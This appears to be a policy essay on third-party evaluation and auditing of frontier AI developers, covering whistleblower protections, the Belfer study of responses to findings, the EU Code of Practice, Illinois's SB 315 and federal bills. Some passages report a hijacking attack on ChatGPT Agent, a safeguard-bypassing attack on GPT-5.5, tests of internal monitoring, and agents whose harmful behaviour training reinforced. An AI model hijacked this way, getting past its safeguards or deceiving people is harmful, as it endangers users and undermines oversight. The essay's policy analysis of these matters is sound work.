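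A company has good reason to worry about work conversations it cannot review. Disappearing messages also hurt the researchers, who may be unable to prove that they shared nothing sensitive. But many people use the feature out of habit, and using it is not evidence of a leak.

It is still unclear what the three shared, whether their managers had approved it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by other employees. If it had, the researchers could have broken a rule and still been dismissed for another reason. OpenAI announced new work with METR in November, so the dismissals did not end that relationship.

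Earlier dismissals at OpenAI led to similar disputes. In February 2026 the *Journal* reported that the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content (CNN, 2026). KFGO reported that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said its human resources department had given him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). These cases don't establish a pattern of retaliation, because outsiders have not seen the evidence behind OpenAI's decisions and reporters, unlike courts, cannot compel the company to produce it.

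### Why evaluators need staff who can speak

Outside evaluators need employees to point out missing records and to confirm what the company says. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found weaknesses in an older version. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched the weaknesses that affected its current systems, but METR had not checked this. An engineer who worked on the patches would know whether OpenAI's claim was true.

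A company can make exposure of a problem much less likely without silencing every employee who knows about it. Suppose ten employees know and each has a 10% chance of telling an evaluator or a reporter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 3%, the combined chance falls to about 26%. This assumes that they decide independently, but in practice one person speaking up may encourage or frighten the others.

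### Whistleblower protection and its gaps

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. To qualify, they must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This part of the law would therefore not protect an employee who reports that a chatbot gives biased advice.

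Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. OpenAI had already introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024. In October 2024 it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative. The publication followed the controversy over the exit agreements, which had also led Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan to question Altman about the company's protections.

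OpenAI expanded the policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. The policy now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, and the company promises to acknowledge reports within two business days. When someone has reported retaliation, the company will check on them 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer, but found important gaps. The policy does not explicitly commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, though OpenAI may do these things anyway. It is unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate where no law already prohibits retaliation, and the policy does not describe how to appeal if the company dismisses a concern.

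By late January, Anthropic had published a policy covering breaches of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. The table shows how protection for an OpenAI safety employee in California depends on whom they tell.

| Person the employee tells | Protection |
|---|---|
| Someone at OpenAI with power to investigate | SB 53 for catastrophic risks and breaches of that law; company policy for other concerns |
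| Attorney general or a federal authority | SB 53 on the same conditions; company policy also recognizes the right to report to agencies |
| METR or another outside evaluator | None specifically under SB 53; depends on the company's rules and its agreement with the evaluator |
| Journalist or campaign group | None specifically under SB 53; confidentiality agreements still apply |

OpenAI (2026) says its confidentiality agreements bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Developers have real secrets to protect, but details of a safety problem in an unreleased model may also count as trade secrets.

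SB 53 would therefore probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if he had used them to warn of a catastrophic risk. To use the law, he would need to show that he also raised such a risk with an authority or through the company, and that OpenAI dismissed him for doing so.

Federal law does not fill the gap. As of January 2026, Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it does not cover an employee who warns only a manager.

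AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is weak evidence for the warning, because most employees probably report to their own company first. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is still sensible, since an employee who tells the wrong person may lose protection they would have had if they had given the same information to someone else.

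## Whether companies act on findings, and what the law requires

Developers rarely have a legal duty to respond to outside findings, so a finding can become public and still change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence that developers respond anyway. Casper has long favored stronger outside scrutiny, and he led the 2024 paper that called black-box audits insufficient.

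### What the Belfer study counted

The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided the reports into 1,120 findings about frontier models, then narrowed these down.

| Rule | Findings that met it |
|---|---|
| Distinct finding about a frontier model | 1,120 |
| Adverse result from a test or other evidence, about an identifiable model or developer, that could be a credible hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks | 211 |
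| Also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers set in advance | 179 |
| No specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented | 154 (86% of the 179) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly connect it to the outside finding. A general promise to keep improving safety would not count. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received a response that met these criteria.

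Policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings in any documented way, and just one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure measures a lack of public evidence, and a company may act on a finding without leaving any. It might fix a flaw quietly to avoid helping attackers, or leave the evaluator uncredited for fear of lawsuits. It might also address several findings with one broad change to a model and mention none of them. Some findings were only about three months old when the study came out, which is not long if the fix requires retraining a model.

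If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 significant findings, or 57%. That would be a much better record, but outsiders could not tell which findings had been dealt with. The count could also overstate how many problems companies have fixed, because a documented fix may not work.

This finding affects the earlier condition, under which a company withholds a bad result when its gain, *g*, is greater than the chance of exposure times the resulting loss, *p* × *L*. In the invented example, *g* was 10 and *L* was 50. Suppose instead that the company loses 50 only when exposure leads to a serious response, which happens 14% of the time. The average loss from exposure is then 7, less than the gain of 10, so the company benefits from withholding even if exposure is certain. The real loss is probably higher, since a company can suffer bad publicity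 without changing its model, but the example shows why better access and freedom to publish may not be enough.

### Two findings that led to changes

OpenAI's response to a test by CAISI, a US government body, is the kind of case the study was designed to find. In September 2025 the company said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the computers it was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

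In the second, less reassuring case, Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found an attack that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request it tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI's own tests may have been good, but a company is not the best judge of whether its own fix worked.

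Both findings concerned a specific weakness that engineers could address quickly. A finding that a model tends to deceive people is much harder to act on, because there may be no known way to remove the tendency without retraining the model. Some companies may therefore have not responded more because they lacked a remedy than because they lacked interest. But they could still have restricted access or delayed the release, and the study would have counted either as a response.

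### Whether voluntary evaluation gives companies cover

Some campaigners against catastrophic AI risks think voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. In their view, testing a model for dangerous abilities makes sense only if somebody can stop a company from releasing a model that has them. Otherwise, a developer can invite well-known evaluators, mention them in the system card and release the model whatever they find. The evaluators' reputation then makes the release look more responsible than it was.

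These critics also object to where the burden of proof falls. Under voluntary evaluation, a developer may go ahead unless someone shows that its model is dangerous. When experts disagree about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe, the critics would rather make the developer show that it is safe. A few weeks of testing can easily miss a danger, so if the burden is on outsiders, the developer benefits whenever they run out of time.

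Statements from the industry and evaluators lend some support to these complaints. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists building confidence in safety claims among the benefits of outside assessments. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an earlier podcast interview that she would not describe the organization's work up to then as meaningful oversight. Among other constraints, confidentiality agreements left METR with no formal authority to alert anyone to a concern.

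Companies can also keep the most important question out of a voluntary investigation. According to MINT Lab, OpenAI and METR agreed on a scope for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that excluded how the agents' behavior had arisen during training and how to address it. OpenAI wrote in its own account, published the same day as METR's, that training had reinforced the behavior. An adviser to California's emergency services office then called for an outside investigation of that subject.

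Connecticut has gone further by offering companies a possible legal benefit. Under a law it passed in May 2026, the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations, expert bodies that check AI systems against standards the state sets. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This is a reasonable reward for passing a demanding check, but if the check is weak, the support could make it harder for injured people to win in court.

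Defenders of evaluation reply that it helps bring about the laws its critics want. Lawmakers can more easily require a test that organizations already know how to run. AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law. US drug regulation is also an encouraging precedent. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required them to show that new drugs were effective, each time after a drug disaster caused a public outcry. Evidence of danger helped move the burden of proof onto the companies, and evaluators may be able to provide such evidence about AI before a disaster occurs.

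AISI says that testing also helps governments understand new risks and prepare for them, even if the developer does nothing. It says it does not aim to designate any system as safe, but a developer can still mention AISI's tests in a way that gives readers a more favorable impression.

The Belfer results support the first part of the critics' case by suggesting that developers often feel free not to respond publicly. They do not show that evaluation makes things worse, since there is no comparison with a world in which nobody tested the models. The claim that evaluators have drawn money and talent away from campaigns for stronger laws is especially hard to check. Published adverse findings seem clearly better than none, but an evaluator's involvement should not count in a developer's favor unless readers also know what the evaluator found and what the company did about it.

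### The evaluation duty in the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is the most important European rule on outside testing. It applies to companies that sign it and whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions.

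The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It applies only if the company has no good reason to expect new kinds of risk and the new model generally scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. This should rarely exempt a new flagship, which a company usually releases because it is more capable. But the company makes the comparison itself, and a model with the same scores may still behave differently.

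The second exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator early enough and cannot find one. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a company might have a genuine need for this exception, but it could also make a failed search more likely by offering unattractive terms.

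Signatories choose their own evaluators, and the Code has no rule on payment. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, which includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why there were no outside evaluators. The public may get much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive information.

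After a bad finding, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or restrict or withhold the model. The European Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and if the evaluation reveals a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the AI Act, so they also apply to companies that refuse to sign the Code.

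### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start on January 1, 2028. A developer that later grows large enough to be covered has 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

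An Illinois act requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

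The ban on financial interests presumably refers to shares and similar stakes, because otherwise it would disqualify every auditor the developer paid. Auditors would therefore still have the incentive that the Gujarat experiment exposed, to go easy on a client to keep its business. Illinois also lets companies choose their auditors. MINT Lab reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

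Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to post a "high-level summary" online, according to Crowell & Moring. This lets the developer disclose selectively, although the auditor would know if the summary was misleading. The law would be stronger if the auditor wrote or approved the summary.

An audit of compliance can also miss the main problem if the safety framework itself is weak, because a company could follow it fully and pass. A vague framework would be even easier to satisfy. The audit should still catch some serious failures that outsiders could not otherwise detect, such as a company skipping tests it has promised to run.

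Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the bill, and that private citizens have no right to sue. The penalties are up to $3 million per violation, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need an audit. Before passing the bill, lawmakers delayed its start date by a year and clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of trade secrets, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

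| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding |
| What the outsider checks | Risks from the model | Whether the company follows the Act and its own framework |
| How often | For each new model, with two exceptions | Every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the outsider | The company | The company |
| Who pays | Not specified | Presumably the company |
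| What the public sees | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risks | A high-level summary within 30 days |
| After a bad finding | The company decides if the risk is acceptable; the Commission can intervene | The attorney general can sue over a violation |

The EU and Illinois approaches would catch different failures. An evaluator under the EU Code might discover that a model can help build a weapon, while an Illinois auditor might discover that the company ignored its own release procedure, and each could miss what the other found. A developer that operates in both places could face both checks, and the auditor would benefit from seeing the evaluator's report.

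### California, New York and the weaker alternatives

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But Illinois's audit requirement may matter outside the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers operate nationwide. The audit also covers a company's general compliance, so the company can hardly limit the benefits to users in Illinois.

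California has started to regulate AI auditors. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organizations apply to the state for designation as independent verification organizations if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could help buyers avoid unqualified auditors and would give a later mandate something to build on, but neither requires companies to undergo a check.

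Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organizations would be useful. An Ohio bill would let such organizations apply for a voluntary license, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or their methods became obsolete. This power is valuable because an evaluator that is independent when it applies may take on a large client the next year.

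### The threat from Washington

Federal law could replace the Illinois audits before they begin. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would block state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Those subjects make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI.

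The bill would put stronger checks in their place. Large developers would have to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The very largest would also have to hire verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department to assess them every six months. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model. Unlike a $3 million penalty, a suspension could cost a developer more than it gained by ignoring a finding.

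The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June, would have auditors judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, but auditors would have to decide how much protection is enough in a field with few agreed standards. CAISI would license the auditors and receive an annual budget of $100 million. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, which would make it safer to publish unwelcome findings but could also protect careless auditors.

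By October 2026 neither proposal had become law. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER bill and was also discussing with Anthropic and Google an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN). The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under government supervision. An AI version might hire experts more quickly than a government agency could, but it would need similar supervision to keep its member companies from grading themselves.

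The threshold for government action would matter as much as the audits. Anthropic proposed a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out more common harms, which fall well below the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The standard could also be hard to meet for the risks it does cover, since evaluators can often show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that a disaster is imminent.

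President Donald Trump has also tried to limit state rules without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A bill like FRONTIER is a more direct threat to state laws, because Congress can override them. Its effect on outside scrutiny would depend on whether the final version keeps the federal audits as well as the ban on state ones.

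### How aviation deals with recommendations

US aviation offers one example of a duty to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. When it sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing, and the public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable or the reasons for refusing.

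This duty falls on the government and not directly on aircraft manufacturers. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the same department, can issue an airworthiness directive that makes a repair compulsory for every affected aircraft. Investigators therefore don't need the power to ground a plane, as long as a regulator has it and must explain any decision not to use it.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of large online platforms, and Cooley compares these with the Illinois audits. A platform that does not get a fully positive audit must report within a month on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead. The "high-level summary" that Illinois requires need not include any of this.

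With a rule like that for AI, the Belfer researchers could have read the companies' replies to the 154 findings instead of searching for signs of a response. Some replies would be evasive, and others might show that the evaluator was wrong. But a 90-day deadline would be too long for serious problems, because a developer can release a new model in that time. Developers should have to respond to serious problems before release, or within days if the model is already in use.

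A written reply also does not show that a fix works. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator retest the system after the company corrects it, and check that the corrections have not caused new problems. A panel of other evaluators would consider technical disputes, and anything still unresolved would stay in the assessment record. Under such a system, AISI would have had a right to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI would have had to provide a version that AISI could test.
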